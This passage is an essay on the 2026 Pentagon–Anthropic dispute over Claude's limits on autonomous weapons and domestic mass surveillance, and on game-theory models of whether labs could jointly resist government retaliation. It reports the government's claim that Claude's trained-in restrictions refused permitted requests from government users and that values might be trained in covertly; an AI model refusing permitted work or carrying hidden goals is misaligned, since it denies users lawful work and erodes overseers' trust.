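# Why organizations fold or resist under government retaliation, and whether AI labs could hold shared safety limits

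## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

State retaliation is a penalty that a government imposes on an organization because of what the organization said or refused to do. An organization threatened with retaliation can fold by accepting the government's demand, or resist by refusing and then either bearing the penalty or contesting it. Universities, law firms and news organizations have all faced that choice. In February 2026 the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, faced it too. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in government documents since September 2025) shut out Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. OpenAI, a rival lab, announced a replacement deal within hours. The government denies that it punished Anthropic for its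 speech, and two federal courts, each reviewing a different part of the penalty, have disagreed about whether it was lawful.

### From contract to blacklist

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year the relationship went well. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy, its terms for customers, barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets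 with no person in the loop. The policy did allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff AI models. The Pentagon wanted to replace every usage restriction with a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. These became its safety limits, meaning uses that a lab refuses to allow any customer; much of the press calls them red lines. From December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. In the AI strategy of the Department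 of War (2026), a memorandum dated January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have gone against a standing order.

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said his many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that shuts a supplier out of US defense systems as a security danger, and would stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law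 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and make it supply Claude without the limits.

Two days later Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as indispensable. They do contradict each other as descriptions of Anthropic, and Judge Lin later counted that against the government, but they are reasonably compatible as bargaining tactics. Blacklisting punishes a refusal, and compulsion makes it pointless, because the Pentagon would get an unrestricted Claude anyway. A lab that took the Defense Production Act threat seriously would have had little reason to accept blacklisting for a limit it was about to lose.

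Amodei still refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He offered to keep working with the Pentagon under the two limits, or to help it move to another provider. *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks. By then, however, the company had turned down what *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) described as the Pentagon's "best and final" offer.

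At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that had Claude in their systems, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out, and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic had given "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and that he was directing the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

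Hegseth then formally made two designations on March 3, under two laws, and Anthropic received notice of both on March 4. One uses 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other uses 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Both laws require the secretary to find first that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Michael had signed the four-page memorandum of reasons on March 2, calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying he thought they were "very close".

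### Why the Pentagon wanted the clause, and why Anthropic refused it

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's limits would slow the military down and undermine its authority. In January he wrote that the Pentagon must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of making a model do what people intend. In his post of February 27 he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go past one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.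 The government's lawyers later went further, arguing that Anthropic might train its moral views into a model without telling the Pentagon. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought this worry well founded, because Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin was less persuaded by the government's evidence. The refusals it cited to her, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the military operation.

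Anthropic, also a party to the dispute, gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He allowed that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered joint research to make the systems dependable, which the Pentagon did not take up. That limit could in principle lapse when models improve, but better models would not remove his objection to mass domestic surveillance, which he wrote "is incompatible with democratic values". Where such surveillance is legal, he wrote, this is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was data that the government can buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements and web browsing. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of any person's life, and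 do so for everyone at once.

The surveillance limit matters only where the law would permit the surveillance, because the "all lawful uses" clause already excludes anything illegal. The Pentagon was therefore right that Anthropic was withholding something the law allowed, and a promise to follow the law could not have met Anthropic's concern. Whether a company or the government should decide what is allowed in such cases is a question of legitimate authority, which contract language was unlikely to settle.

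### Shopping, regulating and punishing

A government that breaks with a supplier may be choosing another supplier (as any customer can), regulating an industry, or retaliating.

Anthropic concedes that a customer can leave for almost any reason, including dislike of the terms. Amodei called the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists the ordinary tools the Pentagon could have used: ending a contract in the government's interest or for breach, getting a prime contractor to drop a subcontractor, declining to award new work, and in extreme cases suspending or debarring the firm, with notice and a formal chance to answer. Anthropic would have lost a customer if the Pentagon had ended the $200 million agreement and bought from someone else.

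Regulation means a rule that applies to every firm in the same position, regardless of what the firm has said publicly. A statute forbidding AI companies to restrict lawful military use would be regulation, even if it were unwise. Hegseth's January order partly resembles regulation because it treats all AI vendors alike, but it is a purchasing rule that binds only those who want to sell to the Pentagon.

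Retaliation here means that the government singles out one organization for what it said or refused to do, and penalizes it by more than ceasing to buy from it. American constitutional law uses a narrower test for speech. A firm must show that it engaged in protected expression, that the government's act would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the expression was a substantial motive for the act. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Judge Lin found in August that Anthropic had met the test. In September the D.C. Circuit, reviewing the § 4713 designation, held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,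 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A penalty for refusing a contract term can therefore fall outside the constitutional test and still be retaliation in the broader sense, if the government does more than stop buying from the firm.

Hegseth's ban on contractors using Claude is the clearest case to test this on. An airline that flies troops for the Pentagon might use Claude to answer emails from holidaymakers. Claude plays no part in what the Pentagon buys from the airline, so forbidding the airline to use it is not a choice of supplier. It is hard to call the ban regulation either, because the airline could switch to a rival's model with the same technical weaknesses, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ban takes away Anthropic customers who have no connection to the military use of Claude, and Hegseth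 announced it in a post about the company's arrogance and ideology. Lin called it a "secondary boycott", meaning a boycott of those who deal with the target.

The rule the Pentagon put in writing was narrower than the total ban in Hegseth's post. A defender of the ban might fairly worry that contractors' systems run together, and that an engineer who uses Claude on civilian code will eventually carry its output into a weapons program, but that worry supports a narrower rule than a total ban. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the same day as the post, argued that the secretary had no authority for a total ban. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the formal letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later told Judge Lin's court that contractors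 could keep using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted that there was no sign at the time of the post that the Pentagon had put the decision into effect. The total ban may never have had much legal force. Still, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm about the measures, so a threat of this kind can do damage before anyone enforces it.

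The designations are harder to classify. They cover the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it, which is roughly what a customer controls. But they also give Anthropic a label that Congress wrote with saboteurs in mind, and they took effect before Anthropic could respond.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has some useful terms for describing what Anthropic and its rivals faced. Suppose two bakeries on the same street are each deciding whether to close on Sundays. The bakers are the players, and what a player gets from a given combination of choices is its payoff. If both close, each gets a day of rest and loses no customers to the other, for a payoff of 3 each. If both open, they split the few Sunday customers, for a payoff of 1 each. If only one opens, it gets 2, and the closed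 bakery loses customers and gets 0.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Both bakers closing is an equilibrium, because a baker who opened alone would drop from 3 to 2. Both opening is also an equilibrium, because a baker who closed alone would drop from 1 to 0. This is a coordination game, in which each baker's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If the payoff for opening alone rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each baker then does better by opening whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Someone who saw both shops open on a Sunday could not tell which game the bakers were playing, because both games can end that way.

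The labs' choice resembles the bakers', with keeping a safety limit in place of closing. But the government is a third player that can change the payoffs, by blacklisting a lab that keeps the limit and giving the contract to one that drops it. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors amounted to a claim that Anthropic would be holding out alone and that the Pentagon would lose little by punishing it. If no lab capable of the work would sign the clause, the same punishment would leave the Pentagon without the models it says it needs. The question is when several labs could keep the same limit in equilibrium if the government can punish one of them and hire another.

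## Resistance as a coordination game

Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, studied an older version of this question, asking why some rulers respect limits on their own power even though they command the army and the police. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argued that officials respect limits when it is in their own interest, and that citizens can make it so by acting together against a breach. In his account, courts and written constitutions have only the force that people's reactions give them. That suits the case of a firm in dispute with the government that would normally enforce its rights.

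### A ruler and two groups

The model has three players: a ruler, whom Weingast calls the sovereign, and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and chooses whether to transgress against both groups, one, or neither. A transgression is a government act that breaks a limit its subjects believe it must keep. Confiscating property is the usual example. A and B see what the ruler has done, and each then decides whether to challenge it or acquiesce, without knowing the other's decision.

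When a transgression succeeds, the ruler gains, the victim loses, and some wealth is destroyed. Challenging the ruler costs a group something whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups join, because a ruler can stay in power with the support of one. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned the model into a laboratory game with payoffs they chose themselves. In their game, the victim loses 6, the leader gains 3, and the other 3 is destroyed.

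If the ruler transgresses against both groups and each expects the other to acquiesce, neither challenges, because challenging alone would leave a group worse off and achieve nothing. A ruler who foresees this goes ahead, so abuse is an equilibrium. If each group instead expects the other to challenge, both do, because together they can defeat the transgression. A ruler who foresees that leaves both groups alone, so respect for the limit is also an equilibrium, at least if the ruler has to treat the two groups alike. The two cases differ only in what the groups expect of each other, not in wealth, weapons or law.

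Weingast calls limits of this kind self-enforcing. No higher authority imposes them, and the ruler keeps them because breaking them would do the ruler more harm than good. When they work, nobody has to challenge the ruler, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a well-behaved ruler is decent or afraid of being challenged.

In Weingast's account, coordination is hard because the groups differ in wealth, beliefs, and dependence on the ruler, so they disagree about which acts deserve a challenge. He doubted that scattered groups could easily settle these differences by themselves. A ruler can exploit the disagreement by transgressing against one group while the other looks on or even approves.

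### Two labs and a government

Two frontier labs, A and B, can take the place of the two groups. The numbers below are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of what a real lab stands to lose. Each lab gets 8 per period, say a year, if the government respects its safety limits. A lab whose limits the government breaks loses 3. Challenging the government lowers a lab's payoff by 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds. The government backs down only if both labs challenge. Everyone knows these numbers, each lab cares only about its own payoff, and the labs choose at the same time.

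If the government targets both labs, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| **A acquiesces** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

Both labs challenging is an equilibrium, because a lab that backed out alone would cut its payoff from 7 to 5. Both acquiescing is also an equilibrium, because a lab that challenged alone would cut its payoff from 5 to 4. Both labs prefer the first equilibrium, but a lab that is unsure what the other will do may still acquiesce, because that guarantees it 5.

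If the government targets only A, the table changes, because B keeps its 8 unless it spends 1 to help.

| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **A acquiesces** | 5, 7 | 5, 8 |

B now gets 8 by standing by and 7 by helping, whatever A does. A can work this out, so it accepts 5 rather than challenge alone and get 4. In the only equilibrium, with payoffs (5, 8), the government breaks A's limits and meets no resistance. Better communication would not help, since A already correctly predicts what B will do.

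If the players meet only once, a government that can pick its target has no reason to respect both labs' limits, because it can always break one lab's limits safely. Cason and Mui confirm this for their version, which has three equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that no player randomizes. The leader abuses both subjects in one equilibrium and only one subject in each of the other two.

The Pentagon's conduct in early 2026 partly fit both tables. Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every AI vendor, which resembles a demand on both labs at once. The ultimatum of February 24 went to Anthropic alone. January was the better time for the labs to refuse together, since each had something to lose from the same order. By late February, a rival could help Anthropic only by harming its own interests.

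Anthropic refused anyway, which a lab with these payoffs would never do alone. Either refusing mattered to the company regardless of the outcome, for the sake of its conscience, staff or reputation, or it thought it might win without the other labs, for instance in court. The simple game leaves out both possibilities.

Even within a single period, A could get B's help through payment or conviction. A gains 2 from B's help (7 instead of 5) and B loses 1 by giving it, so a transfer of 1.5 would leave both better off, if each could trust the other to keep the bargain. Conviction matters if B holds the same safety limit and minds when the government breaks it at A, so that standing by lowers B's payoff by v. B then compares 7 with 8 − v, and prefers a joint challenge whenever v is more than 1. Cason and Mui found the same thing with social preferences, a willingness to give something up for the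 sake of how others fare. If enough subjects have them, joint resistance becomes an equilibrium again even when the leader targets only one. It is not the only equilibrium, though, because B still needs to believe that A will fight.

### When the bystander may be next

B's calculation also changes if the game continues. Suppose that if B stands by now, the government will target B in each later period with probability p. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight B gives to a loss one period ahead relative to the same loss today. A loss two periods ahead then has weight δ², and so on.

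Helping A gives B 7 now and 8 in every later period. Standing by gives B 8 now and, on average, 8 − 3p in every later period. Helping therefore costs 1 today and saves an expected 3p in each period after that. Adding up the weights on all later periods gives δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Helping pays when

3pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

or, rearranged, when δ is at least 1/(1 + 3p). If B is certain to be the target in every later period (p = 1), it should help as long as δ is at least 1/4. If the chance is one in two, δ must be at least 0.4, and if it is one in ten, about 0.77.

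A patient company can easily meet these conditions. With δ at 0.9, B should help even if it puts the yearly risk to itself at only 4 percent. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the contest ends, for example because a new administration drops the demand, so a lab that expects to outlast an administration has less reason to fight it. If B sees a one-in-four chance each year that the contest ends, δ falls to 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and the risk to B must then be about 16 percent a year before B should help.

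The result depends on assumptions that all favor resistance. A must challenge too, and one joint challenge must be certain to succeed and end the government's attempts for good. If B stands by, the assumptions are that nobody helps B later, B acquiesces each time, and p never changes. Each breach causes a loss of 3 in the period when it happens and none afterwards. There can be no last period that everyone knows about, because B would stand by in it, and expecting this would undermine cooperation in the period before, and so on back to the start. The government also gives B nothing for standing by, although OpenAI got a contract.

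The assumption that helping makes B safe is probably the weakest. If B still faces a yearly probability q of becoming the target after helping, the condition becomes 3(p − q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so the benefit of helping depends on how much it lowers B's risk. A government that targets helpers can raise q above p, and then helping isn't worthwhile however patient B is.

Cason and Mui based their criticism of Weingast on this point. Weingast had stressed that repeated dealings let citizens reward and punish each other. Cason and Mui pointed out that repetition also lets the ruler respond to what citizens did earlier, which makes it a "two-edged sword". In their account, the leader keeps abusing A as long as B stands by, but turns on B as soon as B helps. B then depends on A to help in return, and A may not be the kind to do so.

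In their experiment, leaders targeted subjects who had challenged them on someone else's behalf. Leaders used divide and conquer less often when the game was repeated than when it was played once, but they still chose it at least half the time. When the experimenters reshuffled the subjects' labels each round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had helped, subjects became significantly more likely to resist on another's behalf. This is good evidence that fear of being singled out had held them back, at least in a laboratory game with small stakes. AI labs can't hide in this way, because the Pentagon knows which vendors have refused its terms. Later, Cason and Mui replaced each individual player with a group and found the same rates of abuse and resistance, which makes it a little safer to apply the results to companies.

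### What constitutions and pacts add

If respect for limits depends on expectations, something has to coordinate those expectations. In Weingast's theory, a constitution does this by stating in advance which acts count as transgressions, so that groups with different interests recognize a breach and expect each other to react. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) calls his constitutional standards "red lines", the same phrase that much of the press used for Anthropic's two limits.

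The likeness is limited. A constitutional line helps because both groups treat it as theirs, but Anthropic wrote its limits as terms for its own customers. Other labs had not agreed that breaking them would be an offense against everyone.

Weingast tested the idea on England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced King James II. In the early 1680s the Crown had moved against the Whigs, the party that wanted to curb royal power, with the support of the Tories, who were loyal to it. James then turned on the Tories, pushing many out of local office when they would not back his religious policy. Leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and in 1689 a Declaration of Rights listed James's offenses and the limits on future monarchs. The Tories were bystanders who did not foresee that they would be the next target in time to help the Whigs, and the parties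 united only after the Tories were attacked too. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) treats crisis as the ordinary setting in which constitutions form, with 1688 as one of two main examples.

Elite pacts, agreements between the leaders of rival groups, work in a similar way. The leaders agree on limits and on what counts as breaking them. A pact lasts if each side prefers it to the old conflict and will defend it against its own leaders as well as the other side's. The second condition is hard to meet because people must oppose a government that is treating them well.

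People whom a government has not harmed do sometimes join a challenge to it. In the late 1790s the Federalists, who held the presidency under John Adams, prosecuted opposition editors for criticizing the government. Econlib, an economics website, quotes Weingast's explanation that enough Federalist voters thought their own party's use of power illegitimate to put Thomas Jefferson in office in 1800. The government had not harmed these voters. Voting against a government is a much smaller sacrifice, though, than losing a contract for challenging it. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. The two sides never agreed on the limits to government power over slavery.

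Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a constitution must lower the stakes of politics, so that losing power is bearable, and create focal points, options so conspicuous that people expect each other to choose them. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that the signal to protest should be public, because citizens who each see different evidence of how a government performs will struggle to protest at the same time. With a fixed election calendar, everyone can see whether an election is held, so if the government cancels one, citizens all learn at once that it is time to act.

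Levinson (2011), in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises a deeper objection. Explaining political restraint by appeal to courts, federalism or self-enforcing constitutions "just pushes the puzzle back", because politicians who can break a promise can presumably also override the institution that is supposed to hold them to it. This does less damage to Weingast's theory than to any theory that relies on a document to restrain politicians, because in his theory people enforce the limits and the document only marks when they should act. But his theory still has to explain why people keep expecting each other to act. Abuse and respect for limits are both stable in his model, so it can't be used to predict which of them a society will get.

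In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) tried to supply more of that explanation by modeling a legal order with no state to enforce it, in which ordinary people do all the punishing. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) compares the argument with the wider literature. Most scholars, they write, assume either a government strong enough to punish or a population that already likes obeying rules. Hadfield and Weingast start instead from decentralized punishment, in which people refuse to deal with an offender or damage the offender's reputation. This works only if the punishers have a reason to take part and agree about what deserves punishment. The two define law as a shared scheme for classifying acts as punishable or not, together with an institution that can clarify how the scheme applies to new cases.

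In the same model, people will coordinate on such a scheme only if it is, among other things, stable, open, universal and clear. The two limits that Anthropic kept differ greatly in clarity. Whether a weapon can select and attack a target without a person in the loop is a fairly clear question, though borderline systems exist. "Mass surveillance" is much vaguer. One lab might apply the term to any bulk purchase of location records, while another might wait until an agency used the records to build profiles of named people. Two labs that sincerely shared the surveillance limit could still disagree about whether the Pentagon had crossed it, and that disagreement would be enough to stop a joint challenge. On this account, the labs would need common wording and a trusted body to interpret it, as well as good intentions.

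Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that the theory is incomplete. They say the rule of law describes an equilibrium and does not reside in any particular institution, and that they do not yet know how to build such an equilibrium where none exists. This gap is the part of the theory that matters most for the labs.

### Coordination game or prisoner's dilemma

Commentators often explain the failure of threatened firms to stand together as a prisoner's dilemma. When leading law firms accepted the Trump administration's demands, Adam Smith, Esq., a website about the business of large law firms, compared each firm to a prisoner in a separate cell, driven by self-interest to confess. OpenAI's quick deal suggests the same comparison for the AI labs.

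The website's own explanation fits a coordination game better than a prisoner's dilemma, though the comparison may still be right. The explanation emphasizes that neither prisoner knows what the other has chosen. That makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where confessing is the better choice either way, but it matters a great deal when the best choice depends on the other's. The website also quotes the philosopher David Hume on two neighbors who want to drain a shared meadow. Hume thought they would manage it because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. This matches Weingast's condition that a challenge needs both groups. Hume expected a thousand neighbors to fail because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The prisoner's dilemma fits that case well, since one person's shirking barely affects the result. There are only a handful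 of frontier labs, so their situation is closer to that of the two neighbors.

As with the bakers, a small change in the payoffs can turn one game into the other. In the first table above, a lab that acquiesces while the other challenges gets 5. If it also gains business worth 3 from the other lab, it gets 8, which is more than the 7 it would get by joining the challenge. Acquiescing is then the better choice whatever the other lab does.

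Labs in a coordination game need assurance, and a believable promise from each to refuse could be enough. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma would break that promise, so they need a penalty for folding. Normally a state would provide one by enforcing a contract between them, but here the state is their opponent. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, sees this as the general predicament of elites, who must deter a government from abusing power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks. He suggests that elites can get out of it by acting together, because a government's threats are believable only if they are easy enough to carry out, and joint action can make that harder.

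OpenAI's deal does not show which game the labs were playing, because a rival with either set of payoffs would not have come to Anthropic's aid once the government had singled it out.

Better evidence would come from how firms react to news about each other. In a coordination game, a firm that learns that its rivals will refuse becomes more willing to refuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same news makes folding no less attractive, and possibly more so, because the firm could win the business its rivals lose. A firm that promised to refuse if three others did, and kept its word when it could still have folded, would be acting as if it were in a coordination game. So would a firm whose internal emails showed that it wanted to refuse but gave in because it thought nobody else would refuse. If financial accounts showed that firms that gave in then won clients from firms that refused, the payoffs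 would look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

For the labs, the most useful records would date from the weeks after the January memorandum, when the demand still applied to all of them. Hegseth's remark to Amodei that his other vendors had never raised such concerns is weak evidence that the labs were in a coordination game. Telling a lab that it stands alone is a good way to discourage it from resisting in such a game, but would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where giving in is the better choice whatever the others do. Hegseth may only have been reporting what his vendors had told him, though.

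### Officials who will not carry out the order

All this assumes that the government does whatever its leader decides, but a ruler needs soldiers, police and clerks to carry out decisions. Dragu and Polborn show in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that these people can restrain a ruler even when citizens do nothing.

In their model, the ruler picks a policy, which may be legal or illegal, and officials then choose how much effort to put into it. An official who carries out an illegal order risks prosecution or a ruined career if the ruler later loses power, and the risk grows with the official's involvement. Officials therefore put less effort into illegal orders, so the ruler may do better with a legal policy than with a preferred illegal one that officials carry out badly.

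Officials face a coordination problem here too. If most of them work hard at an illegal order, the ruler probably stays in power and they are unlikely to be punished, so each can safely work hard. If most drag their feet, the ruler is more likely to fall and punishment is more likely, so each has reason to hold back. In an example from Dragu and Polborn, officials put an effort of 2 into legal orders. For illegal orders there are two stable levels of effort, about 1.88 and about 0.59, under the same laws and penalties. When officials settle on the higher level, the ruler loses almost nothing by breaking the law, and he obeys it only if the policy he wants is within about 0.12 of the legal limit. When they settle on the lower level, he obeys even if that policy is 1.41 away, more than eleven times as far. Most of the restraint in this example comes from what officials expect of each other,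 and only a little comes from the penalties.

The paper cites the Arab uprisings of 2011. Rulers lost power in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not fire on the crowds, but held on in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers were willing to fire. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they differed in many other ways. The model also suggests that a ruler might get around the restraint by keeping illegal policies secret, appointing relatives and loyalists who would fall with the regime anyway, or writing vague emergency powers into the constitution.

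Naqvi and colleagues add that the law can protect officials who refuse. A government that has returned to legality cannot lawfully punish someone for having disobeyed an unlawful order. An official who expects legality to return therefore has less to fear from refusing, and if enough officials expect it, their refusals help to bring it about. Naqvi and colleagues assume that everyone can see clearly when the government has broken the law, which they acknowledge is an idealization.

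This kind of restraint is relevant to each of Anthropic's limits. It depends on people who can worry about their future, and a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can't be deterred by the threat of a lost career or a trial. Amodei defended the weapons limit by arguing that current models are unreliable. Dragu and Polborn's model provides a different argument for the limit, which would apply even if the weapon were perfectly reliable.

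Officials are much less help in limiting surveillance. They have reason to resist illegal orders, but the Pentagon's clause covers only lawful uses. If the law allows combining commercially purchased records on millions of Americans, an analyst ordered to do it could not expect a later government to prosecute those who complied or protect those who refused.

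## Whether the government's demand is an abuse at all

In Weingast's model, the two groups can act together only if both regard the ruler's act as a transgression. Agreement is easy when the ruler confiscates property, and much harder with the "all lawful uses" clause. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the Pentagon was defending democratic control of the military or forcing a company to take part in something the company believed was wrong. A lab that took the Pentagon's side would have no reason to join a challenge, whatever it expected the other labs to do.

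However, the Pentagon first demanded the clause and then punished Anthropic for refusing. People disagree far more about the demand than about the punishment.

### The case for the Pentagon

The government's argument starts with accountability. Hegseth wrote in his February 27 post that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, agrees. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, rather than companies seeking a profit. Froman, who also considers the labs' side, states the principle more generally in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*: the people have given the state a near-monopoly on violence, and only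 the democratic process may decide how the state uses it.

One objection is that a secretary's memorandum involves little democratic process. Congress never voted on "any lawful use". Rosen points out in *Expert Comment* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule requiring rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, is internal policy and not a statute. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Trump told the Pentagon in June to rewrite it. The government can reply that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. That is a good reply, and it settles who commands the military, but a company can accept it without agreeing to supply everything the commander may lawfully want.

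The government also argues that a supplier's limits amount to a veto, as Hegseth told Amodei in February. But a veto stops an action, and Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. By May it had agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). The government answers that switching takes time. Claude was the only AI model in the military's most sensitive work at the time of the ultimatum (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026), so Anthropic's limits could have had the effect of a veto for some months.

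The government's case becomes stronger as more labs adopt the same limit. A limit kept by one lab is a condition of sale, but if every capable lab kept it, the Pentagon could not buy the forbidden use at any price, and "veto" would be a fair description.

The Pentagon also argued that the law already takes care of the worst uses. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called access for all lawful purposes "a simple, common-sense request". Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, explains that the Pentagon did not say it meant to spy on Americans unlawfully, only that obeying the law is the government's responsibility and need not be written into a vendor's code. Rosen objects that existing law leaves significant gaps on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's premise also fails to explain why it opposed the limits, since limits that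 only repeated the law would not have restricted it further. The best answer is that even such a limit gives the vendor a say in what the law means, and the vendor's lawyers may read it more strictly than the Pentagon's do. That is a legitimate worry, but it does not show that the worst uses are illegal.

The last charge is that the company is unreliable. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company that markets itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology "in its own defense". Thayer adds that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Chuck Flint, who directs the Coalition for Affordability and Prosperity, similarly argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic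 battleground* (2026) that institutions such as defense agencies and hospitals cannot risk being surprised or locked out, so they have to control how they use the technology.

Anthropic, however, had put its limits in writing from the start and had offered to help the Pentagon change providers. Flint objects to rules that can change after the fact, but here the Pentagon changed them. Even so, a handover takes months, and within days of the ultimatum the United States was at war with Iran and reportedly relying heavily on Claude. Even a limit known in advance can therefore leave the military without a capability when it needs it. That is a reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on such a supplier, and perhaps to replace it, but a much weaker reason to label it a security danger.

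### The case for the lab

The labs' argument starts from the right to decline a sale. Castro calls this a basic symmetry of the market, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell and on what conditions. He mentions companies that pledged in an open letter not to weaponize general-purpose robots. Even Thayer grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but complains that Anthropic, instead of declining, wanted to stay inside military systems and keep its conditions.

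Castro replies that contractors in fields such as aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set safety standards and operating limits. The comparison fits Anthropic's weapons limit better than its surveillance limit. An aircraft maker sets a maximum speed because the wings may fail above it, and the weapons limit, as Amodei explained it, is the same kind of limit. But the maker does not tell the air force whom it may photograph from the plane. The surveillance limit is a moral condition on use, so it needs a separate defense.

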